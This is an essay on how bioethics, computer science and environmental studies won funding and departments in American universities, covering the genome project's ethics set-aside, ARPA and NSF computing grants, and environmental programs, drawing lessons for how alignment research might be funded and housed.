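Bioethics also gained an unusually durable source of money from the Human Genome Project, the effort to map and sequence all human DNA. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. At a press conference on October 1, 1988, he responded to a reporter's question by setting aside 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget for studies of the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetics. Juengst, the first chief of the office that distributed the money, calls the anonymous reporter perhaps "the real hero of the story" in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996). He notes that Watson's decision surprised the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH.

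Watson's promise soon spread to the Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, which contributed 3 percent of its genome budget after Senator Al Gore complained that it had set nothing aside. In 1993, Congress made the commitment law for NIH alone, requiring its genome center to spend "not less than 5 percent" on the subject. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller program, while NIH's continued. A voluntary set-aside is easier to end than one required by law, though the two agencies also differed in other ways.

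The set-aside grew with genetics, from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.5 million in fiscal 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), as NIH's genome center is now called. An endowment with a 4 percent payout would need almost $590 million to produce as much, and nobody had to raise that capital or persuade a donor to renew a gift. But the set-aside mostly pays for projects, so a university that wants a permanent professor of genetics and ethics still has to find the salary. In 2023, about 60 percent went to research that scholars had proposed themselves, 11 percent to training grants that they had proposed, and 22 percent to centers and other ventures that NHGRI had initiated.

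### Could ELSI bite the hand that fed it?

People on both sides of the genome project disliked the arrangement. A senior NIH official asked Watson why he wanted to subsidize "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'." Critics of the project suspected that Watson was buying off the people most likely to make trouble. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, said it wouldn't ask NIH for money, because it wanted to keep its views independent.

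Juengst conceded that a grant might subtly influence a scholar, but said that the disappointment of being turned down or the pride of having refused to apply might do so too. He suggested watching for systematic differences between the conclusions of funded and unfunded scholars, which would be a good test. He also pointed out that the grants let university researchers choose their own questions and had other scholars judge the proposals. NIH once canceled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, but reinstated it after the decision caused a national controversy.

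His best evidence is what the grantees wrote. Dorothy Nelkin criticized the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work, and Stephen Hilgartner studied how the project set its priorities, including those of the ELSI program itself. One geneticist said after a review meeting that it was the only federal science program he had seen "that feeds the dogs that bite it." A former head of the program picked these examples, so they show that some grantees didn't hold back, but not how often others did.

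But Juengst admitted that the program could not sponsor a debate about whether the genome project was a better use of public money than the alternatives. He thought this might be as it should be, since the people running a project are poor judges of its priority. A similar limit on alignment research would be serious. If a fixed share of a frontier lab's budget, or of a government program to build advanced AI, paid for alignment research, the researchers could probably study how to make the systems safer, but they might find it much harder to get money to study whether anyone should build them.

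ELSI also had a working group, which advised NIH and the Department of Energy and developed policy proposals. A dispute in 1996 showed the limits of its independence. Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on the genetics of behavior. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned over what she saw as interference in its budget and positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy." The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent and asked why the split between science and social consequences was 95 to 5 instead of 50 to 50. After an outside review recommended a new structure, the remaining members resigned as well.

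This episode doesn't refute Juengst's defense of the grants, because the working group never had the protection that grantees had. Professors with ELSI grants worked at universities and answered to peer reviewers, while the working group sat inside the program it advised, and Collins could say no. For alignment, this suggests that a funder's money is less dangerous when it goes through peer review to people employed elsewhere than when it pays for an advisory body inside the funder's own organization.

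Dolan and colleagues reviewed the program after three decades. They leave readers to decide whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence or whether its policy work moved to new federal committees, though they say few of those committees were truly independent of NIH's priorities. They credit ELSI research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind the Supreme Court's decision against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. Before the program, they say, there was almost no literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology.

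They think agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, and that it would be a mistake to demand a direct effect on policy from every ELSI program. But they suspect that NHGRI's interest in bringing genetics into medical care has shaped what it funds, and that a new review, which they didn't carry out, might find gaps in work critical of genome science. Their paper comes partly from a Stanford center that the program funds, so the fact that it raises the problem is slight evidence against the strongest version of the charge.

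### ELSI in 2025 and 2026

The program is still running. In May 2026, NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed to continue the program's grant calls with only minor changes. Larger projects would last up to five years and exploratory ones up to three. These terms are longer than those of most grants now available for alignment.

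NHGRI, which houses the ELSI program, is cutting the number of its targeted grant calls and has fewer staff to manage grants, according to its acting director in NIH's *Inside Extramural* (2026). It has also begun to commit the full budget of more grants at the start instead of year by year. This protects projects from later budget cuts, but a four-year grant then uses four years of money at once, so the same budget can start fewer new projects during the changeover. Ginexi told Congress that at least 5,468 grants across NIH had been terminated or suspended by April 2026 (*Ginexi Written Testimony*, 2026), but she gave no separate figure for ELSI.

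A statutory share offers only partial protection against this. If the budget shrinks, the five percent shrinks with it, and the rule doesn't protect any particular grant. The set-aside has outlasted Watson, Collins and the genome project, which makes it more durable than almost anything else in bioethics, but it remains tied to one institute at one agency.

### What medical schools did to the subject

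The first bioethics centers employed mostly philosophers and theologians. Lawyers and doctors joined in the 1970s, along with a few nurses and social scientists. By the 1980s, many new centers were opening in academic medical centers, which combine a medical school with hospitals. Working there gave bioethicists access to patients, colleagues and students, but it also changed what they had to publish. A philosopher can earn a promotion with a book, whereas medical schools wanted articles in leading medical and scientific journals, which mostly publish empirical studies.

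From the mid-1990s, more bioethicists began to collect data. They studied, for example, what patients understand or what doctors do, and spent less time arguing about what doctors ought to do. By the early 2000s, social scientists and clinicians with training in empirical research held many of the posts at bioethics centers, and most of the posts at some centers, according to *Bioethics Centers*. NIH's grants also encouraged this shift. Dolan and colleagues report that an expert group that reviewed the ELSI program in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical or economic analyses, and thought that NIH's standard type of research grant might be the reason. Juengst joked that NIH scientists found a proposal to write a book quaint.

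Funding also influenced what bioethicists studied. When a workshop participant asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander answered that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. Some bioethicists still make that complaint. Fabi and Goldberg, whom Dolan and colleagues cite, argue that funders' focus on genetics and other new technologies neglects the needs of much of society and disproportionately harms people of color. Even the Hastings Center, which doesn't answer to a medical school, now has a grant of nearly $1.5 million from NHGRI for work on gene therapies.

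The change was partly a gain. Callahan thought that ethicists should start from the facts, and he was proud that his 500-page book on abortion contained 300 pages of data. A researcher who counts how many patients misunderstand a consent form can tell a hospital something that a philosopher can't. But the host institution still decided, by its own standards, which questions researchers could build a career on.

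Alignment researchers in computer science departments face similar incentives, since their colleagues tend to judge them by papers at the main machine-learning conferences. Experiments that fit into a conference paper will probably do well in these departments. Slow theoretical work may need a department that judges research differently, such as philosophy or mathematics, or an institute that can set its own standards for promotion.

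## How did computer science become a department of its own?

Computer science is a closer precedent for alignment than bioethics in one way, because it needed expensive machines that companies built and most universities couldn't afford. Computer scientists were also much more successful than bioethicists at establishing their own departments. The United States had its first computer science department in 1962, and by 1995 American and Canadian universities had 148 that granted doctorates.

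### Starting inside mathematics

In the 1950s, university computing was mostly a service. A computing center ran a machine for physicists, engineers and often the university's own accounting office. People who wanted to study computing itself worked in mathematics or engineering departments.

Purdue University in Indiana opened the first computer science department in the United States in October 1962, according to *History of the Department* by Rice and Rosen, two of its early professors. The department wasn't very independent at first. It belonged to a division of mathematical sciences whose head also ran the mathematics department, and it shared a graduate committee and a doctoral qualifying exam with mathematics and statistics. Five people taught in the first year, some of them part-time. In 1967, the department moved into the fourth floor of the division's new building. By the start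 of the 1970s, it had 15 professors and was fully independent.

Purdue began with graduate degrees in computer science and a programming course for students in other subjects, and approved a separate bachelor's degree only in 1967. Only 89 students nationwide earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 1966, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Mass enrollment therefore can't explain why the first departments were founded, although it explains much of what happened to them later.

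The National Research Council dates the computer science departments at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon to 1965 and the one at MIT to 1968, though MIT is a less clear case because computer science there shared a department with electrical engineering. Kent Curtis of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, complained about this arrangement when he tried to count computer scientists. He explains in *Computer Manpower* that NSF's own statistics filed departments like those at MIT and Berkeley under the first subject in their names.

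### A science or a service?

Many professors in other subjects doubted that computer science had much to study. Rice and Rosen recall that scientists and engineers often knew computing only from writing Fortran programs and assumed that was all there was to it. A more philosophical objection was that computer scientists, unlike physicists and biologists, studied machines that people had built rather than nature.

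NSF also treated computing mainly as a service. It started in the 1950s with divisions for physics, chemistry and biology but none for computing. In 1967 it combined its computing programs into one office, which spent $11.3 million of its $12.8 million on campus computing services.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's professional society, responded with a list of courses. Its Curriculum Committee on Computer Science had spent much of an earlier draft justifying computer science as a discipline. The final version, *Curriculum 68*, acknowledged that this was still debated. The head of Purdue's department sat on the committee, and Purdue was one of the places that tried out the courses. A university that wanted a department could now copy a curriculum instead of first defining the subject. According to the National Research Council, many of the departments that opened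 in the 1970s drew on *Curriculum 68*. NSF helped by spending $12.3 million between 1968 and 1970 on training, curricula and computer-assisted teaching.

Doctoral programs in computer science trained people whom the new departments could hire. Universities awarded 19 doctorates in the field in 1966 and over 900 in 1995. A survey of 103 new doctoral graduates in 1970 found that 58 had taken academic jobs, where they could vote on the next appointments and judge work by the field's own standards.

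Undergraduate demand then secured the departments, because universities needed people to teach computing whether or not their deans considered it a science. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose from 89 in 1966 to 42,000 in 1986, overtaking mathematics and electrical engineering. At Purdue, 80 to 100 new students a year chose the subject in the early 1970s, and more than 500 did in 1981.

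But nobody really settled the argument. Denning, Comer and colleagues were still asking in *Computing as a Discipline* (1989) whether computer science was a science, an engineering discipline or "merely a technology," three years after NSF had given computing its own directorate, on a par with the physical and biological sciences. Alignment researchers probably don't have to prove that their subject is a science before they ask for permanent posts. They might need something like Curriculum 68, though, so that a university without any alignment researchers knows what it would be getting.

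### Who paid for the research

The U.S. Navy's Office of Naval Research, created in 1946, was one of the field's first patrons. It paid for numerical mathematics, conferences and publications, and members of its staff helped to found ACM. It also funded MIT's Whirlwind computer, which began as a two-year project costing $875,000. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the office's budget for mathematics research, and the office planned to cut the project's funding by more than three quarters. The project survived because the Air Force wanted the computer for air defense. In total, the office spent about $3.6 million on it and the Air Force $13.8 million.

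The most influential patron was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the Defense Department set up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J.C.R. Licklider. Within two years, the office was supporting more computer science research than all other federal agencies combined. Its budget grew from $9 million in its first year to $23 million in 1970.

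ARPA's grants were large, ran for several years and gave researchers a lot of freedom. NSF sent proposals to other scientists for review, but an ARPA program manager with a good idea had to convince only the office director and the agency director. Managers preferred to fund teams. They also didn't have to spread the money around the country, so most of it could go to a few places such as MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. A doctoral student there could usually count on the money lasting until graduation.

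ARPA funded Project MAC at MIT on loose terms. It justified the project to the military as research on command and control, but Licklider wanted to change how people used computers in general. The project developed time-sharing, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have the whole machine. It also paid for $1 million of work at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. From 1963 to 1970, Project MAC received $25 million, which is very roughly $250 million at today's prices, or several times the Alignment Project's entire budget.

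ARPA's approach had a drawback for a young field. It trained many researchers at a few well-funded laboratories, and most couldn't expect to continue the same work elsewhere because other universities didn't have that kind of money. These researchers took their tools and methods into other jobs instead.

NSF funded many more universities. Between 1958 and 1970, it spent $66 million on campus computing centers, and it also supported individual researchers at a wide range of institutions. One study estimated that federal agencies supplied about half the support for campus computing in 1963. From the mid-1970s to 1995, federal money made up about 70 percent of university research funding in computer science. But the universities generally paid the professors' regular salaries, and they had a steady reason to do so because they needed people to teach their students.

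### Did military money distort the field?

The Defense Department provided about 60 percent of federal funding for computer science research between 1976 and 1995. Historically, only a little over a third of its computer science spending went to universities, but that still made it the largest supporter of academic research in the field, according to the National Academies' *Computing the Future*. During the Vietnam War, students protested against military research, and some universities changed their policies as a result.

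The money clearly influenced which research was easy to do. Big systems projects that needed teams did well under ARPA, while individuals and theorists depended more on NSF. The influence became more direct after 1969, when Congress barred the military from paying for research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. The rule didn't last long, but program managers began to want results sooner. When Licklider returned to his old ARPA office in 1974, he found it changed. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and directed ARPA from 1975 to 1977, put more emphasis on applications.

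In 1983, ARPA presented Congress with a $600 million plan that relied heavily on artificial intelligence. Its demonstration projects included a vehicle that could cross hostile terrain and a system that could respond to a fighter pilot's spoken commands. Nearly half the money went directly to companies. Some AI researchers later called the 1980s "years of distraction," because the demonstrations had tied them to overly concrete promises.

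Defenders of the system say that researchers chose most of the problems themselves. The National Research Council calls it a myth that bureaucrats imposed research topics, and points out that ARPA's managers in the 1960s and 1970s were usually academics serving two-year terms. It also contrasts two military programs on computer chips. ARPA's program, which let researchers publish freely and accepted projects with only indirect military uses, contributed to processor designs and workstations that companies soon sold. The other, run from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, required direct relevance to defense and restricted publication. It spent more than $900 million in the 1980s, but few of its chips got into military systems. Slow military purchasing was partly to blame for that, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

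This defense is convincing for the 1960s but weaker for later years. Researchers had a great deal of freedom under Licklider because he and a few other officials believed in it. When Congress and ARPA's leadership wanted something different, the professors had no rule to appeal to. NSF more than doubled its computing office's basic research budget between 1971 and 1973, to $9 million, but this replaced only part of what the military had cut. An alignment center with a generous, relaxed funder could lose its freedom in the same way if the funder's staff changed.

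The worry persisted among computer scientists. More than a decade after 1976, an ACM committee of theorists was still studying how federal money shaped their research, according to The Scientist's *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*. By then, combined funding from the four main agencies had grown nearly tenfold.

### What the computer makers got for their gifts

Computer manufacturers were generous to universities from early on. In 1947, IBM started a three-week course on computing at its laboratory at Columbia University, and thousands of academics and schoolteachers eventually took it. Clemson University's *College and University Computers in the Southeast US, 1955-1961* presents educational discounts as a normal part of buying or renting a machine.

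The companies presumably hoped that students would learn on their machines and ask for the same ones at work. It's hard to measure how well this worked, but competitors took it seriously enough to object. The *Report of the Panel on Large-Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) says that IBM ended its generous academic discounts in about 1972 under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department.

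The discounts didn't give companies control over a university, at least not one with other funding. IBM was MIT's traditional supplier, but it was unwilling to modify its machines for Project MAC, so MIT chose General Electric. The project's early results helped persuade IBM that it would have to offer time-sharing too. Xerox gained even less control by giving Stanford ten experimental Alto computers. The Altos inspired a professor and a student there to design a workstation, a powerful desktop computer for one person, and the student went on to co-found Sun Microsystems. Xerox never managed to sell the Alto successfully.

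The bigger risk for universities was that a discount could disappear for reasons unrelated to them. Company money seems to have been safer when it came from many sources. Stanford's Center for Integrated Systems received fairly small sums from 11 or 12 companies, so no single company could have closed it by withdrawing. The center used the money to support students and professors starting in new areas who couldn't yet attract ARPA funding.

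### The equipment crisis

NSF's program of campus machines stopped in 1972, and IBM's discounts ended at about the same time. No American campus ever had a CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, although researchers at several foreign universities and institutes could use one.

In the 1960s many computer scientists worked rather like mathematicians, with paper and punched cards. By the end of the 1970s they were doing more experiments and needed better machines, but a computing center that served the whole campus couldn't easily give one department the equipment it wanted. Purdue's department got its first general-purpose computer in 1978. NSF's equipment program for computer science departments spent just under $2 million in 1980, which would have been about $25,000 each if divided equally among the 77 American departments that granted doctorates that year.

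In November 1978, NSF held a workshop in Washington on the problem. *Rejuvenating experimental computer science*, the resulting report by Bell, Galler and colleagues, is usually called the Feldman report after Jerome Feldman, who edited it with William Sutherland. The organizers had asked every doctoral department in the country for comments. Three of the six co-authors worked at IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation or Bell Laboratories, companies that universities had fallen behind, and they helped argue for better university laboratories. ACM's leaders then took up the report with NSF's director and officials in Congress and the administration.

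A National Academies panel in the early 1980s found that the best-equipped universities had about as much raw computing power as industry, leaving aside things like terminals and the capacity for numerical work. But few universities had the large specialized equipment of the strong industrial laboratories, such as robot arms, speech hardware and machines set up for performance tests. The panel also said that universities had developed little expertise in chip manufacturing because companies kept their techniques secret, which left industry short of trained people.

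The response to the Feldman report was fairly quick. By October 1980, ACM's president, Peter Denning, reported in *What is experimental computer science* that NSF had new programs and that industry was giving selected departments modest cash grants and equipment discounts. Several remedies followed, and the National Research Council gives their costs and users.

| Remedy | What it supplied | Cost |
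|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Experimental Research grants (NSF) | Equipment shared by several projects, technicians, and help with hiring and keeping professors | $54 million from 1981 to 1985 |
| CSNET (NSF) | Email and network links between departments, reaching over 170 organizations by 1985 | Less than a tenth of the experimental research grants |
| MOSIS (ARPA, later NSF) | Custom chips for researchers at over 360 institutions by 1989 | Part of an ARPA chip program that cost over $93 million in 1982 |
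| National supercomputer centers (NSF) | Time on the fastest machines, for many subjects | $29 million a year at first and $71 million in 1996 |

The experimental research grants were the most direct response to the Feldman report. They paid for equipment that several projects needed but no single project could justify. By 1985 they took up nearly two-fifths of NSF's budget for computer research. CSNET was much cheaper. It connected departments that weren't on ARPA's network, which mostly linked universities ARPA funded. Its success helped persuade researchers that the country needed a general academic network.

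MOSIS let university researchers get chips made despite the companies' secrecy. Carver Mead at Caltech and Lynn Conway at Xerox had worked out simplified rules for designing chips, so a designer didn't need to know the details of a particular factory. Researchers sent their designs over a network to MOSIS, which combined them into batches, had commercial factories make the chips, and returned them in 4 to 10 weeks. Universities could now do experiments they had been unable to do before, though they never got a chip factory or the companies' secrets.

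A similar service for alignment could run outsiders' experiments on a lab's private models and send back the results. But frontier labs would have more reason to refuse than the chip makers did, because the experiments could reveal embarrassing problems with the labs' own products, a risk chip makers didn't face when they manufactured students' designs.

### The Lax report

The mathematician Peter Lax chaired a panel in 1982 on a related problem, the lack of supercomputers for scientists and engineers in all subjects. His panel thought universities couldn't sustain large-scale computing through individual research grants, because researchers then had to choose between spending the money on machines or on salaries. It recommended a national program with shared facilities, fast networks, training and research on new machines. It deliberately proposed no budgets.

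The supercomputer shortage was partly due to poor organization. Leading scientists were clamoring for supercomputers while some existing machines, including ones at the University of Minnesota and Colorado State University, had unused time. The panel took this as a sign that the country had no plan.

Kenneth Wilson, a Cornell physicist and member of the panel, warned that theorists could fill any computer, however powerful, so more capacity might not reduce the complaints. He suggested two levels of access. Every qualified theorist would have enough use of cheaper machines that nobody needed to ration it, which would let students try things without using up a research allocation. The fastest machines would go to a few important programs that had already been tested on the cheaper ones. Wilson's idea suits alignment quite well, since many experiments can start on small models, and it would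 spare doctoral students from writing an application for every failed idea. (Today's shared computing programs come later in the report.)

In 1985, NSF announced $200 million for supercomputer centers at Princeton, Cornell, the University of California at San Diego and the University of Illinois, according to Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U*. Larry Smarr, who would run the Illinois center, had earlier gone to West Germany to use an American-made supercomputer. NSF's program soon grew to five centers.

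The centers did a lot for physics and engineering, and they encouraged work on parallel computing and the web browser. Their benefit to computer science is less clear. Some computer scientists said that the machines were of little use to them and that researchers in other subjects used most of the computing time. A national computer open to everyone could easily leave alignment researchers in the same position, unless they were guaranteed a share.

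### Did the gap close?

*The 1988 snowbird report* (Young, Walker and Gries, 1989) describes "the severe crisis in computing" as over, and for most purposes it was. Computer science departments' spending on research equipment tripled after inflation, from $25 million in 1981 to $75 million in 1995. The federal government paid for about 65 percent of it over the period, and for 83 percent in 1985. Purdue's department moved into a renovated building in 1985, and its research funding increased from $447,000 in 1980 to $3.6 million in 1989. But the problem hadn't gone away completely. In the early 1990s, the MIT Laboratory for Computer Science reported on another federally sponsored workshop about how to improve experimental computer science.

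In 1988, computer science departments spent $45 million on equipment and another $32 million on maintenance, repairs and operation, much of the latter for technicians. An alignment group that receives a free GPU cluster would still need money for electricity and engineers.

Cheaper computing contributed to the recovery along with grants. In the 1980s, workstations gave individual researchers computing power that had previously required a large shared machine. ARPA helped universities buy them, and those purchases made up 80 percent of Sun's sales in its first year. Because the technology was becoming cheaper, a moderate amount of public money could buy universities a lot of computing power. Alignment researchers also benefit from cheaper computing, but the cost of developing the most capable models is rising rapidly. Grants on the scale of the 1980s probably wouldn't be enough for researchers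 who want to study those models, even after adjusting for inflation.

Departments also got relief when students went elsewhere. In the early 1980s, they had far too many students for their staff. A 1983 study that the Computing Research Association (CRA) cites found that computer science awarded twice as many bachelor's degrees per professor as electrical engineering. Money for more posts didn't solve this, because there weren't enough people to fill them. *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), a report from a meeting of department heads, found that the average department had filled only 2.5 of its 3.6 open positions. Purdue's administrators offered the computer science department new posts while it still had old ones to fill. *Computer Sciences at Purdue University 1962 to 2000* (Rice and Rosen, 2002) traces both of the department's crises to national surges in enrollment.

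Universities awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1986 but only about 25,000 in 1995. Even so, the number of departments granting doctorates kept growing. By then, these departments had tenured professors, graduate programs and research grants, so they could survive losing a large share of their undergraduates.

### What alignment doesn't have

Alignment most obviously lacks mass enrollment. It could start as computer science did at Purdue, as a small graduate program protected by a larger division, since that didn't require many undergraduates. But computer science spread to well over a hundred universities partly because students everywhere wanted to take it. Few 18-year-olds are likely to ask for a degree in alignment, and many who are interested would probably be better off with one in computer science. A required course could provide some of the missing enrollment,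 as it did for bioethics, and Purdue's department likewise started by teaching programming to the rest of the university.

Computer science graduates also had many employers to choose from. Curtis compared the computer professions to a giant vacuum cleaner drawing in people from every discipline. Employers also trained people themselves, but they still wanted graduates. The non-profit System Development Corporation had trained more than 10,000 employees in computer systems by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved to other businesses. By 1995, 48 percent of new PhDs in the field took their first job in industry, up from 36 percent in 1970. This demand made it harder for universities to keep staff, but it also gave them a good reason to keep the departments open.

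Most of those employers used computers without making them. If a professor published something that annoyed IBM, the students could still work for an airline or a bank. An alignment student has fewer alternatives, because the frontier labs are both important employers and the companies whose models need checking. A professor who criticizes a lab may worry that it will hurt students' chances of a job.

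Governments and non-profit evaluators already employ some alignment researchers, and the number could grow if new AI laws lead regulators, insurers or large companies that use AI to want their own experts. These jobs would do more for a department's independence than another scholarship from a lab. They would also give a dean who has no opinion on AI risk an ordinary reason to approve a post.

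## How did environmental studies spread through universities?

Environmental studies is the study of how people affect the natural world and depend on it. It draws on subjects including biology, economics, politics and philosophy, so, like alignment, it has no obvious home department. American universities took it up quickly around 1970, and by 2016 just over half of four-year colleges offered a degree in it or in a closely related field such as sustainability. But unlike computer science, it often attracted students without gaining its own professors, and many programs still borrow teachers from other departments.

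### The wave around 1970

In April 1970, millions of Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a national teach-in on pollution and conservation. Congress was also passing environmental laws. The National Environmental Policy Act, signed that January, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects, using both natural and social sciences. Writing these studies was a plausible job for graduates trained in both. Students were also asking for courses more relevant to politics, and their demands helped to create black studies and women's studies in the same years.

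Davey's *Teaching Paradoxes* (2019) argues that this familiar story leaves out the administrators. Northland, a small college in northern Wisconsin, was on spring break on Earth Day. Its president was worried about a recent drop in enrollment, and the turnout elsewhere helped convince him that students wanted environmental courses. His admissions director thought the college should start treating its remote woods as an asset. That summer, the dean asked Bruce Goetz, a new science professor, whether he knew anything about environmental curricula. Goetz said he didn't, but agreed to develop one. Within a few months he was chairing a committee of history, English, physical education and biology professors.

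At the University of Wisconsin-Madison, professors had been meeting since the early 1960s to discuss research that combined the sciences and humanities. Their efforts led to an Institute for Environmental Studies in the months before the first Earth Day, so that day's protests can't have been its main cause.

Muehlhauser, who was looking at advocacy rather than universities, found that the wider environmental movement grew mostly on money from many small funders, whereas a few large funders had paid for early bioethics. Colleges also had a steady reason to fund environmental studies themselves, because the students it attracted paid tuition.

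Universities housed environmental studies in several ways. The cheapest was an undergraduate program that combined existing courses and asked professors from other departments to teach and advise. Berkeley's Energy and Resources Group, which began in 1973, drew supervisors for its graduate students from many departments and also hired some professors of its own. Yale broadened its forestry school, founded in 1900. In 1972, Indiana University opened a School of Public and Environmental Affairs, and Allegheny College in Pennsylvania founded a department.

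*Interdisciplinary environmental and sustainability education* (Vincent, Roberts and Mulkey, 2015) reports that programs created before 1990 are more likely than later ones to have their own department or school. Later programs more often span several departments or sit inside a traditional one.

### Counting the programs

The National Council for Science and the Environment, a non-profit whose members include many universities, counted environmental programs in 2008, 2012 and 2016. Its staff and interns searched the websites and catalogs of American four-year colleges. *Scope of Interdisciplinary Environmental, Sustainability, and Energy Baccalaureate and Graduate Education* (Vincent, Rao and colleagues, 2017) reports that 872 institutions offered 2,361 such degrees in 2016. Nearly two-thirds were bachelor's degrees and a tenth were doctorates.

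According to Kanazawa, the number of institutions grew by nearly 34 percent from 2008 to 2016, which implies there were about 650 in 2008. Most of the growth came before 2012, since the number rose by only 4 percent over the next four years. Sustainability programs grew fastest. Arizona State University started the first one in 2006, and by 2016 there were 266.

But in 2016 the Council began counting forestry, fisheries, wildlife and range management. The number of degrees was 27 percent higher than in 2012 with these subjects and 15 percent higher without them.

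The share of degrees run by environmental departments, schools or institutes rose from 41 to 50 percent over the same four years. Part of this increase may also come from the new definition, because many forestry degrees belong to old schools of forestry. Vincent and colleagues counted 99 more environmental departments than in 2012, and acknowledge that some of the added units teach the subjects the Council used to exclude.

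In a smaller check in 2023, two student interns at the same organization, by then renamed, looked at the websites of 100 institutions. *Should I Major in Sustainability?* (Freiman and Grady, 2024) reports that 91 of them had a sustainability program or a related one. This suggests that universities hadn't lost interest in the subject. It doesn't show that coverage had risen from half of colleges to nine-tenths, because the organization chose the 100 for variety rather than at random, and almost half had doctoral programs.

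### Did the field have a core?

While the programs multiplied, professors disagreed about whether they were any good. Michael Soulé and Daniel Press, who taught environmental studies at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published the best-known criticism, *What Is Environmental Studies?* (1998). They argued that students often studied many subjects but none in depth. The professors came from such different backgrounds that many couldn't follow one another's work, let alone agree on what every student should know. Programs also had too little control over their faculty to fix the problem by hiring.

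In their reply, *Environmental Studies: The Sky Is Not Falling* (2000), Maniates and Whissel surveyed undergraduate programs and found a healthier field than Soulé and Press had described. The two papers conflict less than the reply's title implies, because a program can have plenty of students and a contented director but no say in whom the university tenures.

Later evidence favors Soulé and Press on control. In *Interdisciplinary Environmental and Sustainability Education and Research*, Vincent, Dutton and colleagues (2014) surveyed 354 people who ran environmental programs. Only half of the programs controlled their own faculty appointments. About a third had their own department, school or institute, a quarter belonged to a traditional department, and 43 percent spanned several units.

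Vincent and colleagues report from the same survey that almost half of the programs spanning several units had no full-time professor of their own. The rest typically had one or two, who usually also ran the program. More than half of these programs had no joint appointments. About a fifth of all environmental programs had no dedicated budget, and most received no overhead from research grants, which went to the professors' home departments or the central administration. Program directors have an interest in saying they need more resources, but they are unlikely to be wrong about whether they have a full-time professor.

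J. Timmons Roberts led environmental programs at three universities over more than twenty years, and none could hire its own tenure-track professors. During one joint search, a department tried to exclude the candidates who interested his program until the dean sent a letter reminding it of the terms. Seven years later, the department voted against tenure for the person hired, who had published too little in its core journals. Roberts appealed, citing the dean's letter, and the provost overturned the vote. Several other interdisciplinary hires were less fortunate and left. An alignment center that shares a post with a computer science department would be wise to get the tenure standard in writing before hiring anyone.

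The Council's research, which began in 2003, found that program leaders agreed that the field was about the interactions between people and nature and should train people to solve problems. But they held three different views of the ideal curriculum. Shirley Vincent, who directed much of this research, had earned a doctorate in environmental science at Oklahoma State University. Her program required one introductory course of its own. She took her other courses in six departments and had to work out by herself how they fitted together.

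Sustainability degrees still had no shared professional standards when Freiman and Grady wrote, although their organization was exploring accreditation. Of the 230 program titles they recorded, 105 fell outside sustainability, environmental science and environmental studies, ranging from natural resource management to ecotourism and food systems.

Soulé and Press seem to have been right that environmental studies lacked an agreed core, but too worried about the consequences. Universities will evidently run a degree for decades without one if enough students choose it. Alignment researchers also disagree about what a newcomer should learn, and they may not need to settle this before they start teaching. The disagreement would matter more once a department had to decide which candidates deserved tenure.

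### Three attempts at one university

The University of Washington in Seattle has tried an institute, a program without professors, and finally a whole college.

The Institute for Environmental Studies opened in 1972 and shared its professors with other departments. For most of its history, three scientists and an assistant director active in Seattle's environmental movement controlled it. James Karr, a biologist who took over in 1991, loosened its ties with environmental groups and canceled its Sierra Club membership. He found that professors who would previously have stayed away were now willing to teach there. The institute grew from 12 majors to 60 in four years, and two-thirds of its courses had waiting lists, according to High Country News (1995).

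The University of Washington's environmental institute still closed after the acting provost, David Thorud, called for $19 million in budget cuts across the campus in October 1994. *UW sees $19 million cut; environmental institute may close*, in University of Washington Magazine, reported that the university promised to protect tenured posts. The Graduate School took the largest percentage cut and planned to find most of it by eliminating the institute. A review committee recommended keeping the institute because it thought the region had nothing else like it, according to High Country News, but the administration went ahead. Thorud claimed that the closure would save at least $1 million over two years, while Karr and the committee thought the figure was closer to $350,000.

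In June 1995, the university's president spared two threatened departments, applied mathematics and Slavic languages, but approved closing the institute, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Applied mathematics, Slavic languages saved from closure*. Applied mathematics was just over ten years old, less than half the institute's age, so the president wasn't simply protecting the oldest units. He insisted that he didn't mean to de-emphasize environmental studies.

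Karr suspected that the decision was political. He had signed public statements on logging and salmon, whereas Thorud, a former forestry dean, had supported the timber industry as a member of a state board. Thorud said that cuts in state funding had forced the decision. Whatever the reason, the university could close the institute without losing many professors or grants, which it couldn't have done with a large science department. The institute had no means of keeping any of the research money that its professors brought in, and most of them had a home department to return to. Five departments were already trying to recruit Karr.

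Two years later the university began again with the Program on the Environment, which had "no faculty of its own" (UW Sustainability, *Program on the Environment (PoE)*) and combined courses from across the university into a bachelor's degree.

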